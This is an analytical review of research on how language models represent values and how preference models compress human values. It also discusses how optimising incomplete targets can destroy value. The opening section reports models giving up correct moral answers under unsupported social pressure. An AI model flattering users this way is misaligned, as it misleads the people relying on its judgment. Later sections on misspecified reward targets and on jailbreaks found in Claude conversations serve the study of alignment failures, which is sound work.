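On factual questions, models corrected 40% of their wrong answers and abandoned 32% of their right ones, and *A* averaged 1.58. On moral questions, both shares were 37%, and *A* averaged 1.04. Kim and Flanigan call this tendency to follow good and bad moral advice equally often "directional blindness."

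However, the models' accuracy on the moral questions before any nudge averaged 50.3%, about the same as guessing, and that alone could explain a ratio near 1. Both shares concern nudges against the model's first answer, and they differ only in whether that answer matched the benchmark's label. If the model's answers are unrelated to the labels, this split is effectively random, and both groups should change equally often.

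The low accuracy is suspicious. GPT-4o got only 48.6% of the moral questions right, yet Xu and colleagues' probes did far better than chance on scenarios from the same collection. The problem may be how the study turned the scenarios into two-option questions.

On average, models gave up more than a third of their moral answers because of an unsupported claim about other people's opinions. Among answers that matched the label, the rate of change ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-70B to 68% for GPT-4o-mini. In the seven models where initial probability could be checked, even answers that started above 90% changed 41% of the time on moral questions and 19% of the time on factual ones. However, two of the nine models abandoned correct factual answers more often than moral ones.

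Asking models to reason first raised the rate at which they gave in on moral questions to 51%. The researchers examined transcripts in which a model gave in on a moral question, and in about four-fifths of them the nudge had already corrupted the reasoning. Telling models to judge independently of what others think lowered the rate to 16%, but they also corrected fewer of their wrong answers.

The study recorded no activations, so it doesn't show where the change happened. The nudge may have lowered the act's score on a value direction, or it may have acted separately from any such direction, as in the lunch example. A researcher could find out which by running a fixed probe on each question with and without the nudge. If the score changed a lot, the direction would reflect both how wrong an act is and how many people object to it.

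*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's internal activity using Transluce, a platform that ranks a model's neurons (its individual units) by how strongly they respond to a prompt and attaches an AI-written description to each. Across 54 moral prompts, about 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The highest-ranked of these neurons typically came third in prompts about a runaway trolley and ninth in the other prompts.

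Many of the other prominent descriptions matched the setting. Trolley prompts produced a large group of neurons related to railways. When the five people on the track shared the user's religion, the second-largest group was religious, and when they were fans of a sports team, the largest group was about sports. But in another set of 17 prompts, sports groups were among the ten largest for 8, including some prompts that had nothing to do with sport.

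Dasdan and colleagues hypothesize that a prompt's surface vocabulary selects which features lead, and that the model then works out its answer within that frame. Their data cannot test this. They kept only one response per prompt, so they cannot distinguish an effect of framing from random variation between responses, and they never altered a neuron to see whether the verdict changed. A model also has to represent trains to understand a question about trains, whether or not that representation influences its judgment. Xu and colleagues provide better evidence that wording affects moral readouts, because paraphrasing changed what their probes predicted.

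### When the language changes

In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3.1's moral directions in English and Chinese. They took keywords from a moral foundations dictionary in each language and had Gemini 3 Pro write pairs of sentences around them. The sentences in each pair began the same way, but one ending showed a virtue and the other a vice. In one pair, a person at an animal shelter either volunteers to help or ignores the animals' needs.

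One probe sorted the sentences into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each of the five foundations. At the best layers, its accuracy was about 66% in English and 63% in Chinese, compared with about 10% for guessing. The researchers then trained separate probes for each class in one language and tested them in the other.

How well the probes transferred between Chinese and English varied by class. Probes for degradation, the vice opposed to sanctity, transferred well both ways, while probes for cheating, loyalty and defiance of authority transferred poorly both ways. Probes trained on Chinese and tested on English were more accurate than the reverse for care (by 28 percentage points) and betrayal (29 points). Probes trained on English and tested on Chinese were more accurate for the virtues of sanctity (30 points) and authority (22 points).

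Hu and colleagues explain these gaps by culture. The Confucian idea of *ren*, or benevolence, is broader than the Western idea of care, so a Chinese probe would recognise English examples while an English probe would miss some Chinese ones. They did not test this explanation, and differences in labelling may explain some of the failures more simply. The Chinese dictionary lists incorruptibility under loyalty, so a sentence about an official who refuses bribes is labelled as loyalty, whereas an English speaker would probably label it as fairness. An English loyalty probe could miss this sentence because the labels define loyalty differently, even if the model represents the same idea in the same way in both languages.

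A gap can also appear when the direction is identical in both languages. Suppose that English sentences about care score 3 along it and other English sentences score 1, so the English probe has a cut-off of 2. Chinese sentences about care score 7 and the others score 0, so the Chinese probe has a cut-off of 3.5. The English probe classifies every Chinese sentence correctly, but the Chinese probe rejects all the English sentences and is right only half the time. This gap of 50 points comes entirely from the wider spread of the Chinese scores, so it does not show which language's concept is broader.

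A cleaner test would be to translate the same sentences, keep their labels, and check whether each probe ranks them in the right order. The sentences may still lose some of their moral meaning in translation.

There is better evidence that value directions have similar effects across languages, since Han and colleagues' English vectors also worked in other languages. But a vector can change answers in Chinese even if the model doesn't represent Chinese texts about the value along that direction, because the vector may act on a later step that all languages use.

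If speakers of two languages mean different things by loyalty, it isn't obvious whether a model should have one direction for it or two. A single direction would let a developer use the same monitor everywhere, but the monitor might apply an English standard of loyalty to Chinese text. Separate directions would avoid this, but a score of 2 in one language might have no equivalent in the other. Psychologists have the same problem with purity, which Atari and colleagues could not compare between nations.

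### Whether models have a stable profile of values

Questionnaires offer a broader test, because a model with stable values should express roughly the same priorities across conversations. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked models roughly 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They measured how consistent the answers were across paraphrases of a question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations into four languages. Large models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 were at least as consistent as the people surveyed, although both models and people were less consistent on some topics, such as euthanasia, than on others.

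Base models were more consistent than the tuned models built on them. This may be partly because Moore and colleagues measured consistency by the distance between the probabilities a model gave to each answer. A model that gave "yes" and "no" equal probability on every question would score as perfectly consistent without expressing a view.

Rozen and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings of different values correlate with each other as people's do. They gave six models Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire 300 times under each of several prompts, and mapped the correlations between values as psychologists do with human answers. On such a map, people's values form a circle. With a plain prompt, the models' map looked little like it. GPT-4 also ranked obeying rules first and caring for close people 18th of 19, whereas people rank them 16th and first. The circle appeared when the researchers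 told the models to answer as someone who held one particular value, such as protecting nature. The squared distance from the human map was then 0.10 to 0.23, compared with 0.42 to 0.92 for the plain prompt.

Neither result says much about a model's own values. With the plain prompt, a model gave nearly the same answers every time, which left little besides noise to correlate. With the value prompts, the researchers supplied the variation themselves. In five of the six models, the ratings fell off in a wave with distance from the assigned value. If the assigned value is at angle φ on the circle, then roughly

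scoreᵢ = cos(θᵢ − φ) = cos φ cos θᵢ + sin φ sin θᵢ

This is the two-trait model of human values, with *x* = cos φ and *y* = sin φ, so spacing the values evenly around the circle is enough to reproduce it. The experiment therefore shows that models have learned which values usually go together in a person, which is what they need to play a character.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue that models also have a value profile of their own. They gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries across 625 situations that varied in economic conditions, social norms, danger to the community and hierarchy. They placed the models' average answers in the same ten-value space as those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. Advanced models clustered tightly in a region outside the normal human range. The average distance from the human mean was 0.98 for the larger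 commercial models, compared with 0.53 for people.

The values varied a good deal around these averages. Pressure from social norms changed eight of the ten values, and pressure from hierarchy changed six. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. When models reasoned before answering, most kinds of pressure had 10% to 14% less effect, but danger to the community had 13% more. A model's priorities in any one situation can therefore be quite different from its stable average across all 625, and that average depends on which situations the researchers chose.

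For all ten values, a curve fitted the relation between pressure and answers better than a straight line did. Ratings on a scale with fixed ends have less room to move as they approach an end, so even a model whose internal score rose steadily with pressure would produce a curve. The better fit therefore doesn't show that the model represents values along curves.

### Unstable answers and unstable directions

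The flips under social pressure, the inconsistent views on euthanasia and the questionnaire profiles that shift with the situation are all evidence that models' outputs are unstable. This is a practical problem for anyone who relies on a model's answers, but each of these changes could occur even if the model's value directions stayed the same. A prompt can change other influences on the answer, or it can describe a different situation, which should score differently along the same direction.

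Consistent answers are also weak evidence for a stable direction. A model could represent care differently in English and Chinese and still give the same answers in both. The consistency across translations that Moore and colleagues found therefore doesn't show whether a model uses the same direction in each language.

Evidence against a stable direction must come from activations, and only two of these studies provide it in a usable form. The shifts that Sauter and Schirmer measured mostly point in different directions across dilemmas. Some of this variation is reasonable, because learning that a hostage is your sister has different implications from learning that a patient is. The difference between question formats is a clearer failure. The transfer gaps between English and Chinese could be another, but the labels and cut-offs first have to be ruled out as causes. These results agree with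 Reblitz-Richardson's finding that two "care" vectors from different texts had little in common.

A low cosine is ambiguous in all these cases, because small or varied samples also lower it. A researcher could correct for this by splitting the texts from one context into two random halves and computing a vector from each. If the care vectors from two halves of the English texts had a cosine of only 0.5, a cosine of 0.4 between English and Chinese vectors from samples of the same size would mean that the care direction is largely the same in both languages. If the vectors from the two halves had a cosine of 0.95, the same 0.4 would mean that the direction differs substantially between the languages.

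## How much of people's preferences a few dimensions recover

A questionnaire can reveal only the dimensions its questions cover. Chatbot developers collect a different kind of evidence by showing people two replies to the same prompt and asking which is better. If a few numbers per person could predict these choices, human preferences would seem to have few dimensions, however many words people use to describe their values.

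### A person's weights and a few shared components

An ordinary reward model gives each reply one score, which is the same for everybody. A low-rank preference model gives each reply several scores, called components, and gives each person a weight for each component. Person *i*'s reward for a reply is

*r*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁φ₁ + *w*ᵢ₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is the reply's score on one component and each *w* is the person's weight. The probability that the person prefers reply A to reply B is σ(*r*ᵢ(A) − *r*ᵢ(B)), where σ is the function that linear probes use to turn a score into a probability.

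Suppose the two components are detail and warmth. Reply A scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, while reply B scores 1 and 2.

| Person | Weights (detail, warmth) | Reward for A | Reward for B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.8, 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| Jonas | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.40 |

A new user, Lena, chooses B. If her weights add up to 1 and she always picks the reply with the higher reward, her weight on detail must be below one third, because A's reward minus B's is 2*w* − (1 − *w*) = 3*w* − 1. The model can predict that she would prefer a reply scoring (1, 3) to one scoring (2, 1), although she has seen neither.

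The name "low-rank" comes from the table of rewards, which has a row for each person and a column for each reply. With two components, each person's row is a mixture of the same two rows. For 1,000 people and 10,000 replies, 22,000 numbers (two per person and two per reply) determine all ten million rewards.

A practical system also has to score replies that nobody has rated. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the 4,096 activation values that an existing reward model computes for a reply. Each component is a score along one direction, and each person's reward is a score along a weighted mix of these shared directions. The method learns the components and weights together from one group of people. For a new person, it keeps the components and fits only the weights.

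The number of components does not exactly match the number of ways people can differ. LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so two components leave one free number per person. Representing people with opposite tastes therefore takes two components, such as one that rewards long replies and one that rewards short ones. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) allows negative weights, so a single component for length would serve both groups.

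### Accuracy on new people

The main test with real people uses PRISM, a collection of conversations that 1,500 participants from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Bose and colleagues learned LoRe's components from 643 participants, then used about four example choices from each of another 643 to predict the rest of their choices. LoRe predicted 71% of these correctly, compared with 61% for a single reward shared by everyone.

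Two later groups reran LoRe on PRISM while testing their own methods, and neither found this gain (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026, *One Adapts to Any*; Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*). Like LoRe, both newer methods mix a few shared components, but they estimate a new person's weights using what they learned from other people.

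| Accuracy on new people in PRISM | One shared reward | LoRe | The study's own newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | – |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

The eight-point difference in LoRe's accuracy is hard to explain by chance, because Cai and colleagues filtered the participants in the same way as Bose and colleagues and also averaged over 20 random splits. However, researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. In *PEBS* (2026), a shared reward model with 7 billion parameters also reached 64% on PRISM participants it had not seen. Apart from the original LoRe result, nearly all of the predictable part of a new participant's choices comes from what participants have in common, and personal weights add about one percentage point.

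Weights helped more consistently when each person supplied more data. In a second dataset, 40 people each compared thousands of pairs of summaries. With 100 choices from each person in training, LoRe beat a shared reward on new people by 6.2 points in Bose and colleagues' test, 0.8 in Cai and colleagues' and 2.0 in Lee and colleagues'. People seem to differ in lasting ways that a few weights can capture, although four choices are too few to reveal much about those differences.

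Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 components and picked the number that worked best on validation data, but they do not report which it was. Cai and colleagues found that two components did slightly better than one, and that adding more did not help. Multiplying both of a person's weights by the same positive number never changes which reply scores higher, so two components describe each person with about one number.

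The test could hardly have detected a third component, because each person made so few choices that an estimate of any further weight would be mostly noise. The result therefore shows how many dimensions these data can support, but people's preferences may have many more.

LoRe's highest accuracy, 93% or more on new users, came from simulated users. Each user's preferences were a random mixture of ten existing reward models, so ten components were guaranteed to be enough. Each test pair also consisted of the replies the user scored highest and lowest out of eight, which made the choice as easy as possible. Even when the users' tastes were most diverse, a single reward model shared by all of them predicted 86% of their choices.

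### Components of a good reply

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for components of preference without using data on individuals. They took about 550,000 pairs of replies in which a person or a GPT model had marked the better one. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected reply's activation from the preferred reply's, then applied principal component analysis to the differences. A reward model with 2 billion parameters yielded 2,048 components, each of which can serve as a reward by itself.

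The first component was right on 73.5% of the pairs in RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 73.3% for a reward model trained in the usual way on the same data. Other components did better on particular qualities. The tenth was right on 96% of the pairs that tested humour, compared with 69% for the trained reward model. Luo and colleagues found the tenth component by comparing test scores across the top 100, so a little of the gain may be luck.

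In a fairer test, they used five examples of a quality to set the weights on 100 components, then tested the mixture on other examples. Average accuracy over five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour, rose from 71% to 90%. But mixing 100 random directions in the same way reached 85%, so most of the gain in this model came from having many directions to mix, rather than from using principal component analysis to find them. In a larger model, the best set of random directions achieved only about a third of the gain.

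Accuracy stopped improving at about 100 components, which is far fewer than 2,048 but more than a handful. But Luo and colleagues were counting the ways one reply can be better than another. They did not measure how people differ, because their data did not record who made each choice.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) names 15 dimensions for choices between chatbot replies. The largest, practicality, accounts for 2.5% of the variance in choices, followed by authenticity (1.8%), community focus (1.5%) and structure (0.9%). If the 15 dimensions did not overlap, together they would account for at most 16%. They might still predict choices well if much of the remaining variance is unrelated to what people prefer.

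The number of useful dimensions can also depend on whether the test covers new topics. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) studied the preferences of a language model, Gemma-3-27B, rather than a person. The researchers found one direction that predicted the model's preferences, removed it from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well as before, but its accuracy fell sharply on topics left out of training. Many directions carried information about preferences within a topic, but most of the information that generalised to new topics lay along one. If human preferences are similar, a many-component model of them could seem more accurate than it is until someone tests it on new topics.

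### Easy choices and similar replies

A model can predict most choices without any information about how people differ. Suppose everyone agrees on 80% of the choices, and opinion splits evenly on the rest. A single score shared by everyone predicts all of the first group and half of the second, so its accuracy is 90%. That figure would be the same whether the disputed choices reflected one underlying disagreement or fifty.

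Choices also can't reveal a value on which the replies don't differ. In a low-rank model, the difference between two rewards is

*r*ᵢ(A) − *r*ᵢ(B) = *w*ᵢ₁(φ₁(A) − φ₁(B)) + *w*ᵢ₂(φ₂(A) − φ₂(B)) + …

If both replies score the same on a component, that term is zero and the person's weight on it has no effect. The data then contain no information about the weight, even if the person cares a lot about that component.

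*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with 21 language models on two dimensions from research on national cultures: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression values. People differed widely in which values they preferred in a reply, even within one country, but all 21 models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Someone who wanted a more traditional answer would often have had none to choose from. In a preference dataset built from such replies, people's preferences will therefore seem to vary along fewer dimensions than they do.

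### Thousands of value words

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, identified values from conversations with Claude instead of starting from a fixed list. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's reply depended more on judgment than on facts. Claude then labelled the values its replies expressed, such as "healthy boundaries" and "historical accuracy". It found 3,307 different values in the replies, and 2,483 that users had stated explicitly.

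The 3,307 value labels do not amount to 3,307 dimensions, just as a paint shop may sell 3,000 named colours that can each be specified with three numbers. Many of the labels are close in meaning. For example, the ten most common human values include both "clarity" and "clear communication", and both "accuracy" and "precision". The labels are also used very unevenly. The five most common AI values (helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness) make up nearly 24% of all occurrences, while three quarters of the values each make up less than 0.04%.

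Huang and colleagues grouped the AI values by meaning into 266 clusters, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. These five clusters are not dimensions. The clustering method takes the number of clusters as an input, and values in the same cluster can differ in ways that matter. For example, "patient autonomy" and "team autonomy" are related, but a hospital that protects one may neglect the other.

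To count dimensions, a researcher would need a table of which values appear together in each conversation. If a few components predicted the whole table well, the long list of values would be mostly redundant. Knowing how often each value appears is not enough, because two values can be equally common and never appear together.

The catalogue gives a reason to doubt that Schwartz's list is complete for this purpose. It seemed to contain a counterpart to each of Schwartz's values, but it also includes values such as "logical coherence" and "strategic thinking", which few established lists have anything like. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Claude's work as an assistant, which is often intellectual. The catalogue therefore describes what a chatbot expresses while helping with particular tasks, and only indirectly what people care about. Even the most common human value, authenticity,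 appeared most often when people wanted help with marketing, fiction or job applications.

Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, argue that the 6 to 19 dimensions used in popular surveys will likely fail to give a full picture of the values in language models. They instead propose UniVaR, a network that turns a question and a model's answer into a long vector. They wrote questions about 87 values, put them to 15 models in up to 25 languages, and translated everything into English. They treated each of the 127 combinations of model and language as having its own values, and trained the network to give similar vectors to answers from the same combination.

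The main test used the vectors to identify which of the 127 combinations had produced an answer. UniVaR was right 20% of the time, compared with 4% for the best ordinary text embedding and 0.8% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to about 2.6% on questions unrelated to values, so the 20% did not come only from differences in the models' writing styles. The advantage was smaller with a linear probe, which was 19% accurate on UniVaR's vectors and 12% accurate on the best ordinary embedding.

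This is evidence that models answer value questions in recognisably different ways, but it doesn't show that describing the differences takes many dimensions. Seven yes-or-no scores can distinguish 128 combinations, and the test contained 127. To support their argument, Cahyawijaya and colleagues would have to compress UniVaR's vectors to 6, 10 or 19 numbers and measure how much accuracy fell. They themselves rely on a two-dimensional map to discuss cultural similarities, although it can show only part of what the vectors contain.

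*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a longer list helps. The researchers assembled 31 values, including Schwartz's ten, several moral theories, and concepts such as honour, karma and face. For each question, their method picks the six most relevant values and steers a model towards each in turn. The combined answers covered more of the relevant values, and matched the spread of human opinion better, than when the method always used Schwartz's ten. But the comparison changed both the length of the list and whether irrelevant values were removed. Picking the most relevant few of Schwartz's ten for each question would show how much the longer list contributes.

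### Average accuracy and rare cases

Even if a few components predicted nearly every choice, the errors could be on the choices where they do the most harm. Suppose 10 of 10,000 choices are critical, such as whether to give someone instructions that could kill them, and an error on one of these does 1,000 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary choice.

| Model | Ordinary choices right | Critical choices right | Average accuracy | Total cost of errors |
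|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 of 10 | 89.9% | 10,999 |
| B | 89% | 10 of 10 | 89.0% | 1,099 |

A developer comparing average accuracy would choose A, although its errors do ten times as much harm. This problem exists even before any system optimises its behaviour against the scores.

Principal component analysis can also miss features that are strong but rare. If a feature is present in a fraction *q* of the data with strength *s*, its variance is *q*(1 − *q*)*s*². A feature such as formality, present half the time with strength 1, has a variance of 0.25. A danger to life that is ten times as strong but present in one case in a thousand has a variance of 0.10. The analysis would rank formality first, and a researcher who kept only a few components might drop the danger altogether.

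Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on hard pairs. In Luo and colleagues' smaller model, the trained reward had an overall accuracy of 73% on RewardBench, but it was right on 94% of the ordinary chat pairs and only 47% of the hard ones, slightly worse than a coin toss. After they used 15 examples to set the weights on 100 components, accuracy on the hard pairs rose to 65%.

Averages over people can also hide failures, but these are harder to establish. Cai and colleagues report that their method was right on only 38% of choices for the worst-served tenth of new PRISM participants. Chance could explain this more simply than the method having learned the opposite of what those people wanted. If the method were right 65% of the time for everyone, and each person had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37% and the lowest-scoring half about 53%, close to the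 reported 38% and 53%. Ten is a plausible number, because *PEBS* drew about 19 pairs per participant from PRISM, and Cai and colleagues tested on half of each person's data. Testing the method on a second set of choices from the same people would show whether it really fails them.

The rarest values in Huang and colleagues' catalogue were among the most useful for safety. Labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" mostly appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 each. They pointed to possible jailbreaks, which the researchers passed on to Anthropic's safety teams. A summary based on Claude's five most common values would have missed them.

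A random test set is unlikely to show how a model handles rare cases. *PEBS* used 5,402 test pairs. If a type of case makes up 0.01% of comparisons, a random sample of that size would contain about 0.5 of them on average. To be 95% confident that a model is right on at least 95% of such cases, a researcher would have to test it on 59 of them and find no errors. Finding 59 by random sampling would take about 590,000 comparisons, so researchers have to seek out rare cases or write them.

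## What is lost when a few-dimensional target is optimised

Suppose ten scores summarised people's values well enough to predict nearly all their choices. A developer might then make the scores a target by training or selecting AI systems to raise them. To predict choices, the scores only have to work in situations that people ordinarily meet, but a system that pursues high scores may create situations that nobody has met before, and the scores would have to work there too.

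### What a short list leaves out

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews papers that aim to align models with human values. In 79% of them, the researchers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and in 82% they used preferences as a stand-in for values. Without a definition, it is hard to notice what a target omits, and scores on a list of values like Schwartz's omit a good deal.

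Value ratings measure how important each value is to someone in general, not how much of one they would give up for a certain amount of another. Two planners might both give top ratings to protecting nature and to public security, yet one would drain a wetland to prevent a day of blackouts each year, while the other would do so only to prevent a month of them.

People refuse to make some trades at all. Many would not accept the torture of a prisoner in return for any amount of convenience. If a target subtracts 1,000 points for the torture and adds 1 point for each person whose life becomes slightly more convenient, the torture raises the total score once 1,001 people benefit. A larger penalty prevents this only if there is a limit on the total points that everything else can add.

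A high score for care also does not specify whose interests count. A dam might bring electricity to two million people and flood the homes of 300. The score does not determine how much weight the 300 should get, or whether people not yet born and the fish in the river should get any.

A patient can receive a kidney because someone donated it or because someone stole it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call a reward function consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, not on how it came about. A developer could make such a function distinguish the two transplants by defining the outcome to include its whole history. But the target would still need a term for consent, and neither Schwartz's list nor the moral foundations include one, although liberty comes close.

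Attachments to particular people are harder to add. A father who loves his daughter would not exchange her for a happier, kinder and more loyal child, because he values her in particular and no general quality can replace her. Yet if the target were made of scores for happiness, kindness and loyalty, the exchange would increase the total.

Value lists drawn from questionnaires also tend to miss what nearly everyone values, because factor analysis only finds differences between people. Such a list may leave out drinkable water or being able to remember yesterday.

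Finally, people revise their values. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticises preference-based targets for treating addiction as authentic preference, and for recording that someone prefers A to B but not why. The reasons matter because people often change their minds when a reason turns out to be bad. Many people in 1800 accepted slavery, and a powerful system built to satisfy the values they held then might have preserved it.

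### From a description to a target

An omission that is harmless in a description can be serious in a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a model that can give three replies to a prompt. Each reply's target score depends partly on its true quality and partly on an irrelevant feature.

| Reply | How often the model gives it | True quality | Target's score |
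|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score correlates with quality at 0.88 across the replies the model normally gives, so it would do very well on most tests, but the worst reply has the highest score.

The same target can help or do harm, depending on how hard someone optimises it. With no selection, average quality is 0.74. If a developer samples four replies and keeps the one with the highest score, average quality rises to 0.84, because C rarely appears and A usually beats B. With 100 samples, average quality falls to 0.47, because C appears 87% of the time and wins whenever it does.

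An imperfect target isn't always dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if the target's error is at most ε for every course of action, the true value of the highest-scoring course is at most 2ε below that of the best course. Suppose the best course has a true value of 0.80 and no error exceeds 0.05. The target gives that course a score of at least 0.75, so the highest-scoring course must also score at least 0.75, and its true value is at least 0.70.

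The guarantee requires a small error everywhere, but tests only measure the error on the cases someone tried. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that controls two railway switches. One of the four possible settings causes a crash. A target can match the operators' values for the other three and still give the crash the highest score. With 20 switches, there are 1,048,576 settings, and a target that was wrong only about a single crash setting would have a 99.9% chance of passing a test on 1,000 random settings.

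Cross and colleagues prove more generally that a target can agree with people's values almost everywhere and still reach its maximum at the worst possible outcome. They construct one by adding a thin spike to an otherwise accurate target. They stress that the proof doesn't show that training is likely to produce such targets, and they don't consider this one a natural thing for a system to learn.

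### The argument that value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, made two separate claims about human values. The first, defined in *Complexity of value*, is that a programmer would need a long description to give an AI a complete set of preferences that led it to do acceptable things, if the AI could learn nothing further from people.

The 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* makes the second claim, that a small omission can destroy nearly all the value of what a system produces. Complex things are not always fragile in this way, and simple things can be. Changing a few of the millions of numbers in a photograph makes no visible difference, but the combination to a safe has only a few digits and is useless if one of them is wrong.

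Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. Imagine a system that shares almost all human values except the wish not to repeat the same experience forever. If the system values a life as the sum of its moments,

*V* = *v*(*e*₁) + *v*(*e*₂) + *v*(*e*₃) + …

and no term depends on whether two moments are alike, then the best life repeats the single best moment *e* over and over. Each moment would be excellent by human standards, but hardly anyone would want the life.

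In another example, the system's target includes the feelings people enjoy but leaves out people's desire for those feelings to be about something real. The system produces the feeling of having helped a friend when there is no friend and nobody has been helped. Yudkowsky also imagines the reverse, a system that makes real discoveries in a universe where nobody is conscious to enjoy them.

These examples are persuasive about the values they remove. None of Schwartz's values directly covers whether an experience is real, and although stimulation covers novelty, people who score low on it would still hate to relive one moment forever. But Yudkowsky claims only that some omissions are this bad. He is also describing a system that is powerful enough to shape the whole future and that nobody can correct. A chatbot with no sense of boredom would only be repetitive, and its developer would fix it.

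*On the fragility of values*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises two objections. One is that a system may produce something in large quantities without aiming at it, as modern economies produce carbon dioxide. For example, a system that aimed only at health might keep people educated, because educated people take better care of themselves. It would do so only as long as education remained an efficient way to produce health.

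The other objection is that adding an unwanted goal does less harm than leaving out a wanted one. If a system's goals include everything people care about and also paperclips, it will waste some resources on paperclips but still produce a good world. How much it wastes depends on the shape of its utility function.

### A theorem about missing goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission leads to disaster. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the AI's target includes only some of them. They make three main assumptions:

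- More of any attribute is better for the person, and more of any included attribute raises the target.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up some of them.
- The AI keeps optimising until the target is as high as it can go.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the target omits ends up at its lowest possible level. As long as any of an omitted attribute is left, the AI can score higher on its target by shifting the resources that support it to attributes the target includes.

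Take a budget of 3 to divide among three goods, such as health, friendship and art. Suppose that an amount *x* of a good is worth √*x*, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Sharing the budget equally gives

√1 + √1 + √1 = 3

If the target leaves out art, the AI spends 1.5 on each of the other two, and the result is

√1.5 + √1.5 + √0 = 2.45

The omission reduces the value by 18%. Including all three goods and adding paperclips on the same terms would reduce it less, because each good would still get 0.75 and the total value would be 2.60.

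The loss is much larger if each good is worth the logarithm of its amount:

| Value of an amount *x* | Equal shares | Third good gets 0.01 | Third good gets 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| √*x* | 3 | 2.55 | 2.45 |
| ln *x* | 0 | −3.80 | No lower limit |

In the last row, the combined gain from the other two goods is at most 2 ln 1.5, or 0.81, while the loss from the third grows without limit as its amount approaches zero. This fits a good like oxygen, since no amount of food makes up for having no oxygen. In the first row, the omission causes no loss because each good is a perfect substitute for the others.

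Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the general condition for unlimited loss. For every level of value, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, so no attribute can rise or fall forever without making the world either impossible or worse than that level. If this condition holds, optimising an incomplete target eventually takes value down to any given level or below, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, the guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete target.

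The logarithmic case meets the condition if we measure each good by the logarithm of its amount, because the logarithm can fall without limit. With square roots, an omitted good can't fall below 0, so the total stops falling at 2.45. If goods are perfect substitutes, the condition fails because one good can rise without limit while another falls, leaving the total unchanged.

How much an omission matters depends on how well other goods can make up for it, and only partly on how many goods the target covers. If total value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts of each good, a target that includes *J* out of *L* equally important goods achieves a fraction √(*J*/*L*) of the best possible value. Leaving out one good in a hundred loses half a percent, while a target with only ten of the hundred achieves 32%. If total value is instead a sum of logarithms, leaving out one good in a hundred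 is enough to make the loss unlimited.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, but can put only two of these in the target. With every pair, continued optimisation eventually left the designer worse off than before the system was switched on. When the target was revenue and engagement quality, overall value rose at first, so a short trial would have looked successful.

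### Including everything with the wrong exchange rates

The theorem covers only targets that omit something entirely. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that a target can also include every attribute but weigh them more simply than people's real values do. A weighted sum of ten scores may well be such a target.

In the budget example, suppose the target includes all three goods but simply adds up their amounts, with a slight preference for health:

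target = 1.1 × health + friendship + art

A unit of health always scores more than a unit of anything else, so the AI spends the whole budget on health. Measured by the sum of the square roots of the amounts, the result is worth √3, or 1.73, which is worse than omitting only art. The target has no diminishing returns, so a 10% error in one weight is enough to eliminate the other two goods. If the target instead applied the same weights to the square roots of the amounts, the result would be worth 2.997, almost the maximum.

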